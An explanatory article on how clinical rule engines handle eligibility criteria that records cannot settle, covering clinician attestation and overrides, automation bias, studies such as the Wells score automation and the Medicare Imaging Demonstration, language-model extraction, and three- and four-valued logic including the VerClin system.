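# Human confirmation of clinical rules that software cannot check

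## What a clinical rule engine does and when it asks a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, warnings or checks while they work. For example, a warning appears when a doctor orders a drug and the patient's chart lists an allergy to it. The official US definition is much broader than warnings. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a government glossary entry last updated in October 2026, includes alerts, reminders and guidelines. *The Basics*, from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme for health record software, adds order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition), documentation templates and diagnostic aids.

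A clinical rule engine tests a patient's record against written rules. It can do this by itself when the record holds the information for every condition in the rule as a code or a number. Some conditions, such as whether a tumour lies too close to an airway, aren't recorded this way, and the engine may ask a clinician to confirm them. It then uses the clinician's answer in the same way as laboratory values and diagnosis codes.

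### Facts, rules and an interpreter

Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, distinguish knowledge-based systems, in which people write the rules as IF-THEN statements, from systems that derive their output from machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. A rule engine is the part of a knowledge-based system that tests a patient's data against the rules and returns a result. Each condition within a rule is a criterion. Developers may write the rules in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a standard language for clinical rules and queries that run on health records.

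*A rule-based system proposal to aid in the evaluation and decision-making* (Fernandes, Machado and colleagues, 2018) describes a proposed rule engine for checking radiotherapy plans in Brazil. The engine has three components: a store of facts about the case, a base of rules, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. In the paper's prostate cancer example, the facts are a location code for the prostate, a stage code for an early tumour without spread, a PSA blood test of 8 ng/ml, and a Gleason score (a grade of aggressiveness) of 6. One rule requires an early stage, no spread, PSA below 10 and a Gleason score no higher than 6. The case meets all these conditions, so the interpreter adds a new fact, "low recurrence risk". Another rule, whose only condition is that new fact, recommends external radiotherapy at a total of 75 to 79.2 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation dose).

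Without the PSA value, the engine cannot classify the risk, and without the risk class it cannot recommend a dose. The patient may still be an ideal candidate, so a careful engine needs a third result, undecided, for criteria that it can find neither met nor unmet from the data it has. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule-based checker for AI statements about brain tumours that takes a similar approach. The checker records an absent measurement as missing and may not infer the value from what would be biologically plausible.

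### What the software can read

Structured data are coded or numeric entries that software can read directly, such as a diagnosis code or a potassium level. Free text is prose, such as a clinic letter or a radiologist's report. Images are scans, microscope slides and photographs. Ordinary rule engines work on structured data, and regulators have based their expectations on that. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) listed the data that certified US systems had to support for rule-based advice: problems, medications, allergies and intolerances, at least one demographic item, laboratory results, vital signs, identifiers of implanted devices, and procedures. The list does not include scans or clinical notes. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised certification requirements, so the list is best treated as a record of what rule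 authors could count on in 2024.

A record can also contain a fact in a form that the rule does not read. Sutton and colleagues describe a system meant to ensure that patients received vaccinations after splenectomy, the removal of the spleen, which raises the risk of infection. An entry on the coded problem list triggered the alert, but 71% of patients whose record contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry. The remedy was a second decision support tool to get the problem list filled in.

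Regulation, as well as technology, can limit what a rule engine does with images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which decision support falls outside the definition of a device. The agency's slides on the document, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), describe a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program, but its oversight applies if the program also makes measurements on the image. The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), counts determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as image analysis. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation therefore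 has a reason to leave the scan to a human reader, even where an algorithm could measure it.

### A rule for lung radiotherapy

Stereotactic body radiotherapy delivers very high doses of radiation in a few sessions, aimed at the tumour by a fixed set of coordinates. Doctors use it for early lung cancer, particularly in patients whose other illnesses rule out surgery. A simple rule for offering it has three criteria:

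1. a biopsy has confirmed non-small cell lung cancer;
2. the tumour measures no more than 5 cm;
3. the tumour lies more than 2 cm from the main airways in every direction.

The limits come from real trials. Trial 0236, which the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG) opened in 2004, admitted tumours of up to 5 cm and excluded any in the zone around the central airways. Its checklist accepted biopsy or cytology (loose cells) as proof of the diagnosis. The later protocol 0915 (RTOG, 2009) excludes a tumour "within or touching" the 2 cm zone around the airways, so a distance of exactly 2 cm fails. Its eligibility checklist has twenty numbered questions, on topics from lung function to pregnancy, and the rule above keeps only a few of them. Trial protocols this old are also no guide to present-day dosing.

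The third criterion exists because of harm in an earlier study. RTOG (2009), in protocol 0813, describes a trial at Indiana University in which 70 patients received this treatment for tumours anywhere in the lung. Patients with tumours near the central airways had an 11-fold higher risk of severe or fatal side effects. At two years, 54% of patients with central tumours remained free of severe side effects, against 83% of those with peripheral ones. The size of the 11-fold ratio is uncertain with so few patients at one institution, but the finding led RTOG to exclude central tumours from trial 0236, which gave 60 Gy in three sessions. Protocol 0813 then tested a different schedule on central tumours, with five sessions starting at 10 Gy each. A wrong "yes" on the third criterion would therefore send a patient to a schedule that the trialists withheld from tumours in that position, while a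 wrong "no" could deny a patient a suitable treatment.

The engine can read the first two criteria from the record if the hospital stores the biopsy result as a code and the tumour's size as a number. Under protocol 0813, a person measures the tumour on computed tomography (CT), so software can test the 5 cm limit only after someone has entered that measurement. If the record has no number for the distance to the airways, the third criterion stays undecided until someone opens the scan and judges the gap between the tumour's edge and the nearest of the listed bronchi, which can be difficult to measure.

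### Four requests to a clinician

Hospitals already use prompts that ask a doctor to make part of an eligibility decision. Sutton and colleagues report that at the Cleveland Clinic, an alert appears when a patient's record matches a clinical trial's criteria, and the doctor then completes a form that establishes eligibility. The value of the doctor's answer depends greatly on what the form asks for, and requests that look similar on screen can leave quite different information in the record.

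The software may ask the clinician to **supply a missing fact**. In the lung example, the prompt would be "Distance from tumour to nearest main airway, in centimetres". The clinician measures the gap on the scan and types 2.6, and the engine compares that with the 2 cm limit. The number stays in the record, so a colleague can repeat the measurement and a later rule with a different limit can reuse it.

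The engine may instead ask the clinician to **attest that the criterion is met**. An attestation is a clinician's recorded statement, under their own name, that a criterion is met or an action was done. For example, the clinician answers yes to "Is the tumour more than 2 cm from the main airways?" The clinician has measured the gap and compared it with the limit, but the record includes neither step, so gaps of 2.1 cm and 6 cm leave the same entry. Trial checklists also work this way. Question 14 on the checklist of protocol 0915 asks whether the tumour is within or touching the airway zone, and the answer required for eligibility, N, is printed beside the blank. Question 8 on the checklist of protocol 0813 asks the same thing, but the printed answer is Y because that trial was for central tumours. Staff sign and date the finished checklist, the hospital keeps it in the study file, and auditors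 evaluate it. These steps make the answer traceable to a person, but they cannot supply a measurement that nobody took, and the person reading the scan can see the required answer before opening it.

A third option is for the clinician to **accept or correct a prefilled answer**, which the software has already entered. Suppose a program finds "2.6 cm from the right main bronchus" in the radiologist's report and puts 2.6 in the box. The clinician now has to check that answer for errors rather than find it. If the report describes an older scan and the tumour has since grown, the clinician will notice only by opening the current scan. If the clinician accepts the answer, the software records the same entry whether or not they opened that scan.

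An **override** is a clinician's decision to go ahead against a warning or recommendation from the software. In an override, the engine has already reached a result. For example, the size field holds 5.4 cm, so the engine finds the 5 cm criterion unmet and warns the clinician, who orders the treatment anyway, perhaps because the patient has no better option. The criterion remains unmet, and the clinician does not claim otherwise. If 5.4 was a typing error for 4.5, the clinician should correct the value instead, but a system that offers only an override button will log the data error as a disagreement. How often clinicians override, and how often they are right to, are separate questions from how well they confirm.

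Warnings and confirmations also differ in how firmly they block an action. A clinician can dismiss a soft stop, but a hard stop blocks the action until a condition is satisfied. Protocol 0813 allowed no exceptions to its eligibility rules, so it was in effect a hard stop on paper. A hard stop on an undecided criterion has a drawback, because the quickest way past it is to answer yes.

Logs may not preserve these distinctions. ONC's examples of user actions that certified systems might record are "viewed", "accepted", "declined", "ignored", "overrode" and "modified". "Accepted" could describe a clinician who accepted the software's figure without reading it or one who checked it against the scan. None of these terms means that a clinician confirmed that a fact was true.

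### Assurance or a signature

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. Rubber-stamping is confirming a criterion without examining the evidence for it. They overlap, but either can occur alone. A clinician who examines a scan carefully can still be affected by automation bias if she sees a tumour close to a bronchus but doubts her judgment because the prefilled value is 2.6 cm. Rubber-stamping can happen without any suggestion from a machine, as when a clinician at the end of a long clinic ticks yes in a blank yes/no box without opening the scan. Removing the prefilled answer might help the first clinician but would not help the second.

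Faruq and Deoras divide the errors of automation bias into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared), and add that the bias increases when a decision is urgent. The three-criterion lung rule could lead to an omission. Protocol 0813 also treats a tumour as central if it is immediately adjacent to the membranes around the heart or along the middle of the chest, but the rule does not check for this, and a clinician who relies on it may not think to look.

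The central question about these confirmations is when they add assurance and when they add only a signature. A "yes" adds assurance to the extent that the clinician would have answered differently had the facts been different. This can be put as a probability. Let *p* be the share of patients reaching the prompt whose tumours really do clear the 2 cm limit. Let *s* be the chance that the clinician answers yes when the tumour clears it, and *f* the chance of a yes when it does not. After a yes, the probability that the criterion is truly met is

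*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In an invented example, 90% of tumours meet the distance limit, and clinicians say yes to 98% of those. If they also say yes to 20% of the tumours that are too close, a recorded yes is correct about 98% of the time, so confirmation has removed most of the error. If they instead say yes to 98% of the tumours that are too close, a recorded yes is correct 90% of the time, the same as if nobody had asked. A recorded yes looks the same in both cases, so someone has to compare the answers with the scans to tell them apart, because a count of completed confirmations cannot.

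## Why some criteria cannot be settled from the record

The 2 cm criterion in the lung radiotherapy rule is undecided only because a measurement is missing. Other criteria are undecided for different reasons, and the reason affects which questions are useful to put to a clinician. If the fact is in a clinic letter, someone has to find it and copy it out. If the guideline excludes patients with "severe" kidney failure but gives no cut-off, there is no answer to copy, and a clinician who answers yes is also deciding what "severe" means.

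### Problems in the record

Sometimes the database doesn't record the fact a criterion depends on. *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data* describes an attempt to apply the criteria of an Alzheimer's disease trial to a patient database called OneFlorida. One criterion required a brain image with no sign of focal disease that would account for the dementia, but the database had no data element for this.

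Software also cannot check a criterion if staff record the relevant fact too late. Perry, Hossain and Taylor (2018), in *Assessment of the Feasibility of automated, real-time clinical decision support*, examined two scores used in emergency departments and stressed that automated advice depends on data entered before the software runs. If a doctor examines a patient, orders a scan and writes the notes afterwards, the software cannot use the examination findings when the scan is ordered. In other cases the data exist but the software has no access to them. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* describes turning a set of prescribing rules for older people into software, and reports that several rules had to be dropped for this reason.

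Many facts exist only in free text, sometimes because the coding system has no code for them. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a project on patients with this irregular heart rhythm. The developers found no code for bleeding at the back of the eye, which their guideline mentions, so a general practitioner can record such a bleed only in words.

Wrong or outdated codes cause a different problem, because the engine still reaches a decision. The software described in *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* (Zhang, Rameau and colleagues, 2022) checked the coded problem list for active cancer. It counted eight patients as having active cancer when their cancer was in the past. A system that consults clinicians only about undecided criteria will miss these errors, because the engine has already marked the criterion as met.

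### Problems in the rule

Even a complete and accurate record cannot settle a vague criterion. The guideline in the stroke prevention project gave no cut-off values for severe kidney failure or liver failure, so the developers chose their own. This made the criteria testable, but another team could choose different cut-offs and give the same patient different advice. Vague wording is common. *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness* reviewed 34 written definitions from nine institutions for finding patients with particular conditions in health records, and found something ambiguous or vague in every definition.

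One remedy is to write the computer version of a guideline alongside the text, while the committee can still change the wording. *Development of computable guidelines*, a checklist for guideline developers, recommends this. Automatic translation might help with guidelines that already exist. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes using a language model to turn recommendations from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, into executable rules. The paper suggests that recommendations the model leaves out or translates badly could point to unclear wording.

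Some criteria are meant to require judgement. *The value of structured data elements from electronic health records*, a study of trials in primary care, quotes the exclusion "Considered by the GP to be unsuitable for the project". A committee could replace "severe" with a number, but replacing this criterion would defeat its purpose, which is to get the opinion of someone who knows the patient. Criteria that look numerical can also require judgement. The Alzheimer's trial required laboratory values to be within normal limits or, if abnormal, "judged not clinically significant by the investigator". The engine can pass a patient whose values are normal, but it cannot decide whether an abnormal value is acceptable, even when the record contains the exact number.

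Finally, the software may have all the data it needs but no rule to apply, because whoever wrote the guideline didn't consider that kind of patient or had no evidence to go on. There is then no criterion for a clinician to settle. The software can only report that it has no advice, preferably before anyone spends time entering data.

### How much of a rule software can test

Most attempts to measure the share of criteria that a computer could test have used clinical trials, because trial protocols list their criteria explicitly. In *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record*, five specialist hospitals each picked three trials at random. The trials' 351 eligibility criteria contained 706 separate patient characteristics. On average, 55% of these had a matching structured data element in the hospitals' records.

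The study of primary care trials found a higher figure, 74% of criteria elements. Part of the difference may come from the trials, since specialist hospitals tend to run studies with more technical requirements. The methods also differed, as the 74% is an estimate of what a typical integrated record system could hold, while the 55% comes from the systems of five actual hospitals. In the Alzheimer's trial, 11 of the 36 criteria were not computable and 7 were only partly so, which means software could fully test half of them.

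These percentages overstate what the software can do, for two reasons. First, a data element is only a field, and software cannot use a smoking status field that is empty for a given patient. Second, a patient must meet every criterion to be eligible, so the software must be able to test all of them to confirm eligibility. If it could test each criterion with a probability of 74%, independently of the others, the chance that it could test all the criteria in a ten-criterion rule would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Real gaps cluster, so the true figure would differ, but few long lists of criteria will be fully computable. The software can still rule a patient out by finding one unmet criterion.

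The Alzheimer's trial researchers assumed that every candidate met the uncomputable criteria, such as being willing and able to fulfil the requirements of the study. That may be tolerable in a simulated trial, where the result is an average over many people. In the care of one patient, the same assumption would record a criterion as met when no clinician had confirmed it.

### The Wells score in 202 emergency visits

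Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice with a rule that doctors use every day. A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The definitive test is a CT scan with injected contrast, which exposes the patient to radiation and can harm the kidneys. The Wells score adds up points for seven components to estimate how likely an embolism is before anyone orders the scan. Patients who score more than 4 are "PE likely" and go straight to the scan. The others first have a blood test called D-dimer, and if it is normal the investigation stops. (The study's abstract prints "Wells score >4" beside the wrong group; the methods section has it right.)

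The hospitals' parent organisation already had a Wells tool, but doctors had to enter the components by hand and dismissed it in 65% of cases. The researchers therefore wanted software that could fill in the score from the record. They studied all 202 adult emergency visits at two New York hospitals in May and June 2019 in which the patient had the scan for a suspected embolism. The software read four components from structured data. For two others, signs of a leg clot and coughing up blood, it searched the main complaint in the triage nurse's note for a list of phrases, including 192 for the leg. Two clinicians independently read the full charts to provide a standard for comparison.

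| Component | Points | Visits where chart reviewers found it | Of those, found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in the leg | 3 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| Embolism at least as likely as any other diagnosis | 3 | assumed in all 202 | assumed in all 202 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | 87 | 87 (100%) |
| Immobilisation for 3 days, or surgery in the previous 4 weeks | 1.5 | 22 | 15 (68%) |
| Previous embolism or deep vein clot | 1.5 | 32 | 29 (91%) |
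| Coughing up blood | 1 | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Active cancer | 1 | 47 | 41 (87%) |

The software found every fast pulse because monitors and nurses record pulse as a number. It missed signs of a leg clot in 13 patients. In one, the nurse had used a description that was not on the software's list of phrases. In the other 12, the signs appeared only in the doctor's notes, which the software did not search. The researchers had restricted it to information entered before the scan was ordered, and the triage note is complete by then. The chart reviewers could read doctors' notes that were finished later, on the assumption that the doctor had known the findings when ordering. Some of the software's misses may therefore have occurred because the doctor had seen the swollen leg but had not yet written about it.

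Immobilisation was difficult for another reason, which is that it may leave no trace in structured data. The software looked for stand-ins such as intensive care stays, notes of operations under general anaesthetic, and codes for paralysis of all four limbs. Someone who has spent a week in bed at home may have none of these on record. In 7 of the 22 cases, the immobility appeared only in the doctor's written account of the illness.

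The software also produced false positives. Besides the eight old cancers, it counted some symptoms as present when the nurse had written that the patient did not have them, and it repeated mistaken entries of past clots from the problem list. It still put 186 of the 202 patients (92.1%) in the same risk group as the chart reviewers did.

That figure doesn't test the most difficult component, which is whether an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. This is a judgement that neither the software nor the reviewers could recover from the chart. The researchers reasoned that a doctor who ordered the scan must have been seriously concerned, so they gave all 202 patients the 3 points in both the software's scoring and the chart review. The two methods therefore had to agree on this component.

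The assumption matters a great deal near the threshold. A patient whose only other finding is a fast pulse scores 1.5 without the 3 points and should have the blood test first, but scores 4.5 with them and goes straight to the scan. Once everyone starts with 3 points, a fast pulse, a previous clot, recent immobilisation or signs in the leg is enough to make an embolism "likely", whereas no single finding is enough without them. All 87 patients with a fast pulse were therefore among the 128 that the chart review classed as "likely". The study does not report how many of them would have been classed differently if their doctors had answered no.

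Some of the doctors who ordered these scans probably thought another diagnosis was more likely than an embolism. Only 26 of the 202 patients (12.9%) had an embolism. Doctors also order this scan to rule out a dangerous diagnosis that they consider less likely than another, so an order is weak evidence for the judgement that the score requires. Inferring that judgement from the order is a particular problem in a tool meant to reduce unnecessary scans, because the tool then treats the decision to scan as a reason for scanning.

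Zhang and colleagues recommend that software fill in the components it captures accurately and that the clinician enter the rest. They also want the tool to show the source of each value it extracts, so that the clinician can check it. The judgement about other diagnoses is an obvious one for the clinician to enter. It changes the risk group whenever the other six components add up to between 1.5 and 4 points.

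Scores that don't include a clinician's judgement are easier to automate. The pulmonary embolism severity index estimates how dangerous an embolism is, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the scores that software can derive entirely from structured data. In *Performance of an Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index Score*, an automated version put 477 of 500 cases (95%) in the same risk group as a review by several physicians. The figure for the Wells software was only slightly lower, but it required the researchers to assume the answer to a judgement.

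### When no guideline matches: the Medicare Imaging Demonstration

The Medicare Imaging Demonstration, a much larger project, shows what happens when software cannot connect patients to its rules. Medicare is the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In 2008, Congress ordered a test of decision support for expensive scans, as an alternative to making doctors seek approval in advance. The demonstration ran for two years from October 2011 and covered twelve common procedures, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the lower back and CT of the chest.

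Clinicians had to enter each order and the reason for it into a decision support tool. The tool compared the entry with guidelines from medical specialty societies and rated the order as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. If it could not link the order to a guideline, it displayed "not covered by guidelines". The tools hid their ratings for the first six months to provide a baseline, then showed them to clinicians for the next 18 months. Clinicians could go ahead with an order whatever its rating, with no effect on their pay.

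The research organisation RAND evaluated the Medicare Imaging Demonstration. Its *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction* (2015) reports that 3,340 clinicians placed 117,348 orders, and that the tools could not match most of them to any criteria. Radiology Business' *Demonstration data shows imperfect CDS performance, but one expert is optimistic* gives the unmatched share as 63% at baseline and just over 66% afterwards. The full report to Congress, *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014), uses a larger sample of 139,757 orders and gives nearly the same shares.

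The tools matched far fewer orders to a guideline than the planners had expected. Before the start, a contractor estimated that between 53% and 89% of orders would match, depending on the procedure. For MRI of the lower back, the estimate was 84%, but the tools matched 54% of orders at baseline and 39% later. For CT of the pelvis, the estimate was 53%, but the tools matched 9% in the later period.

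Missing guidelines cannot easily explain all the unmatched orders. Every site used the same guidelines, yet in the later period the share of matched orders ranged from 19% at one organisation to 70% at another. Differences in the mix of specialists explain some of the spread, but the organisations had also built their tools differently. Some tools had drop-down lists of reasons for the scan, and others used a series of questions. Gary Wendt, a radiologist at one of the participating universities, told Radiology Business that the lists were often incomplete, which may have led clinicians to pick a wrong option or "other". Timbie and colleagues also heard anecdotes about similar shortcuts. They could not inspect the matching algorithms, which the organisations treated as intellectual property, so nobody knows how many unmatched orders had no guideline and how many had one that the tool failed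 to find. Clinicians saw the same message in both cases and could not tell whether a different entry would have helped.

The effect on ordering was small. Among rated orders, the appropriate share rose from about 73% to 81% and the inappropriate share fell from 11.1% to 6.4%. Timbie and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement, because the set of orders that the tools could rate also changed. Their other measures suggest that behaviour changed little. No organisation's clinicians switched more than 11% of the orders rated inappropriate to another kind of scan. Total scans fell at no more than two organisations, by one or two per 100 patients, relative to similar doctors outside the project.

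Clinicians resented entering data for nothing. In focus groups, 58 of them estimated that an order took 3.9 minutes on average before the project and 7.2 minutes by the time of the interview. These figures are recollections from a small group, but the complaint was consistent. One general physician described scrolling through the options only to find that "now there's just no guideline to match this", and remembered this message better than any advice. A specialist pointed out that parts of cardiology lack the evidence for a guideline.

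More worryingly, one physician said that colleagues had learned which box would get them the test, and "people just checked that box whether it was a truthful answer or not". Poor matching had therefore damaged the data as well as wasting time. An untrue reason for a scan is a structured entry like any other, so a later rule will treat it as fact.

The American College of Radiology, which writes many of the guidelines, replied that newer technology had made the findings obsolete. But the problem also appeared outside this project. In *The effect of clinical decision support* (2015), a study of hospital inpatients, 73.1% of imaging requests lacked enough structured information for a score, and decision support reduced this only to 68.9%. A more recent trial suggests that matching is not the only obstacle. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging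 requests* describes the trial, which ran from 2021 to 2024 in 26 departments at three German university hospitals. The software scored nearly 66,000 requests, but physicians changed few of those it rated inappropriate. Morton, in *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders*, reports that every department using the system chose to stop using it.

### What language models have changed

Most of these studies predate language models that can read clinical notes reliably. Such models have largely removed one of the obstacles, which is that some facts are recorded only in free text. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model on 200 patients from 20 hospitals, using two scores that estimate the risk of a clot during a hospital stay. With detailed instructions written by specialists, the model found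 all 25 patients with swollen legs and had no false positives. The phrase search in New York had found 54% of patients with signs of a leg clot. The improvement is large, but the comparison is loose because the New York search covered only one field of a triage note and looked for a wider set of signs.

The model did less well with immobility, which the older software had also handled poorly. It found 85% of patients with reduced mobility but only 16 of the 36 medical patients (44%) who were on bed rest. Conversely, 20 of its 105 positive findings for confinement to bed for more than 72 hours were wrong. Ma and colleagues traced such errors to records that did not explicitly describe the patient's activity. In one case, the model inferred long bed rest from notes about a dressing and a raised limb.

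Even software that reads a record perfectly cannot settle a criterion if nobody wrote down the necessary information. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, used a language model to read 584 published case reports and checked whether each contained enough information to settle the patient's category on a clinical score. A report could lack an item and still count as sufficient if no possible value for that item would change the category. Even so, only 52% of the reports were sufficient, ranging from 90% for a checklist used to rule out pulmonary embolism to 13% for HEART, a score for patients with chest pain. Case reports are much shorter than hospital records, so the figures would probably be higher in a hospital where the software could also query laboratory results.

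Some criteria are hard to judge even when no data are missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 750 questions about real hospital records. The systems could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for cases that stay ambiguous after a full review. One question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the record has no blood result from those 48 hours, data are missing, and one more test could have settled the question. If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the results may all be there, but the usual thresholds don't apply, so an expert has to interpret the case.

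The 16 systems chose the correct one of the four answers in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. The reference answers came mostly from agreement among three AI models, which the researchers calibrated against clinicians' reviews, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. All 16 systems were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have deferred than to defer when the record supported a definite answer. If a hospital used such a system to fill in criteria for a rule engine, some criteria that should go to a clinician would already have an answer, so the engine would not request a clinician's confirmation.

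## How a rule engine handles a criterion it cannot decide

If the record doesn't give the distance from the tumour to the airways, the engine still has to return a result for the lung radiotherapy rule as a whole. A program that allows only true and false has to assign one of them to the missing criterion, which means guessing about the patient. An engine can avoid this by carrying a third value, unknown, through the calculation. For many patients the unknown makes no difference, because another criterion settles the result. For the rest, the engine needs a policy for handling the unknown, and developers have chosen very different ones.

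### True, false and unknown

Three-valued logic extends the ordinary rules for AND, OR and NOT to cover a third value, unknown. In the first two tables, the row shows the value of one criterion and the column shows the value of the other.

| AND | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | False | Unknown |
| **False** | False | False | False |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | False | Unknown |

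| OR | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | True | True |
| **False** | True | False | Unknown |
| **Unknown** | True | Unknown | Unknown |

| Value | NOT |
|---|---|
| True | False |
| False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown |

The tables follow from reading "unknown" as "either true or false, but the record does not show which". "False AND unknown" is false whichever value the unknown has. "True AND unknown" is unknown because the result depends on the missing value.

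According to *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* from HL7, the standards organisation that maintains CQL, a logical value in the language can be true, false or null, and null means unknown. Nulls generally spread through a calculation, so if the distance is null, the test "distance greater than 2 cm" is null too. Imprecise data can also produce a null. If the record dates an operation only to March 2026, the engine cannot determine whether it took place before 15 March, so the comparison returns null.

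The three criteria of the lung rule are joined by AND, so one false criterion is enough to make the rule false:

| Patient | Biopsy confirmed | No more than 5 cm | More than 2 cm from airways | Whole rule | Question needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm tumour, distance missing | True | False | Unknown | False | None |
| 3 cm tumour, distance missing | True | True | Unknown | Unknown | Distance |
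| Size missing, 1 cm from airways | True | Unknown | False | False | None |

Nobody needs to measure the distance for the first patient, because the tumour is too large wherever it lies. The second patient's result depends on the distance. If two values are missing, the engine can prompt for one first and skip the other if the answer is no. It makes sense to start with a value that is quick to obtain or likely to rule the patient out.

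These tables handle one operation at a time, so an engine that relies on them will sometimes prompt for a value it does not need. For example, a patient with signs of a leg clot (3 points on the Wells score) and a fast pulse (1.5 points) already has 4.5 points, which is above the threshold of 4. If information on immobilisation is missing, it could only add to that total. But if the engine adds up the components, the null for immobilisation makes the total null. The rule's author can prevent this by having the engine calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and prompt for the value only when those totals fall on different sides of the threshold.

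An engine can also treat missing information as a "no". If a rule checks whether the record contains a code for asthma, the engine returns "no" for a patient without the code, even if nobody asked the patient about asthma. It returns "unknown" only if the rule's author has distinguished "no asthma" from "no entry".

Some conventions treat an unknown result as a pass. Version 2.0.0 of HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* lets authors attach constraints to a library of rules. A constraint fails only when it is false, so "age >= 18" is satisfied when the age is null. To require a known age of at least 18, an author has to write "age >= 18 is true". HL7 points out that the database language SQL follows the same convention, which keeps constraints short. For now, these constraints apply only to a library's settings, such as the period it covers, not to patient data. A developer who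 applied the same convention to eligibility criteria would pass every patient with a missing value.

### VerClin: conflicts, exclusions and a language model

The three values true, false and unknown cannot represent a contradiction. If one report gives the tumour's size as 4.8 cm and another gives 5.4 cm for the same scan, the measurements conflict rather than being missing, so the useful question for a clinician is which figure is right.

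Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, describe VerClin, a research system that uses four values. VerClin answers medical questions posed in free text. A language model first translates each guideline into triggers, which are conditions for applying it, and exclusions, which rule it out. It also breaks the patient's case into separate claims, each linked to the words that support it. A conventional program then compares the claims with the guideline and gives every condition one of four values:

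- **entailed**: the case supports it;
- **contradicted**: the case supports its opposite;
- **both**: the case contains evidence for and against it;
- **unknown**: the case does not settle it.

NOT swaps entailed and contradicted and leaves the other two values alone. The table shows the results for AND.

| AND | Entailed | Contradicted | Both | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entailed** | Entailed | Contradicted | Both | Unknown |
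| **Contradicted** | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| **Both** | Both | Contradicted | Both | Both |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Contradicted | Both | Unknown |

An OR expression is entailed if any one of its conditions is entailed, and "both" again takes precedence over "unknown". The lung rule therefore comes out as "both" if the tumour's size is in dispute and its distance is missing. The missing distance shows up in the overall result only after someone has resolved the conflict.

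VerClin grades triggers as strong, moderate or weak and keeps exclusions separate from them. When the program has proved a trigger, the exclusion affects the result as follows:

| Value of the exclusion | Status of the guideline |
|---|---|
| Entailed | Excluded |
| Contradicted | Matched |
| Both | Unresolved |
| Unknown | Matched |

The last row means that a rule's wording can affect whether it matches. Fan and colleagues did not test VerClin on lung radiotherapy, but suppose a rule's trigger included "the tumour lies more than 2 cm from the airways". If the distance were missing, the program could not prove the trigger, so the rule would not match. If the rule's author instead wrote the limit as an exclusion, "the tumour lies within 2 cm of the airways", as protocol 0915 does, the rule would match despite the missing distance, even though the two versions mean the same thing to a doctor.

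The default of applying a rule without first disproving every exclusion is easier to defend for warnings than for treatment. Fan and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented patient, a 52-year-old man with chest tightness on exertion, a normal first blood test for heart damage, a recent 13-hour flight and a sore calf. The normal test does not rule out a clot in the lung. If the system had to disprove every exclusion first, it might never warn of a clot, whereas an unnecessary warning does little harm.

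Before accepting an unknown, VerClin tries to resolve it in a step called semantic closure:

1. The program picks out the unknown conditions that could still change a guideline's status, starting with those in strong triggers.
2. A language model gives each one of the same four values, using only evidence from the case.
3. A further check compares the label with the evidence the model cited, and changes it back to unknown if the two do not fit.
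4. The program recalculates the result with the new values. It repeats the process until no unknown could change the result or it reaches a set number of passes.

The model decides whether each condition is met, and the program applies the logic. Other models then assess whether each matched guideline suits the case, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer. Nothing checks that the answer follows the guidelines GPT-5.2 was given.

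Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 given text retrieved from the same collection of guidelines. The first two tests use rubric scores out of 100, and the third uses the percentage of usable answers.

| System | HealthBench Hard (1,000 cases) | HealthBench Professional (525 cases) | Part of LLMEval-Med (211 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
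| GPT-5.2 with retrieved guidelines | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

Removing semantic closure lowered the score on HealthBench Professional by 8.65 points to 65.6, which is below the score for retrieval alone. The logic by itself left many guidelines unresolved.

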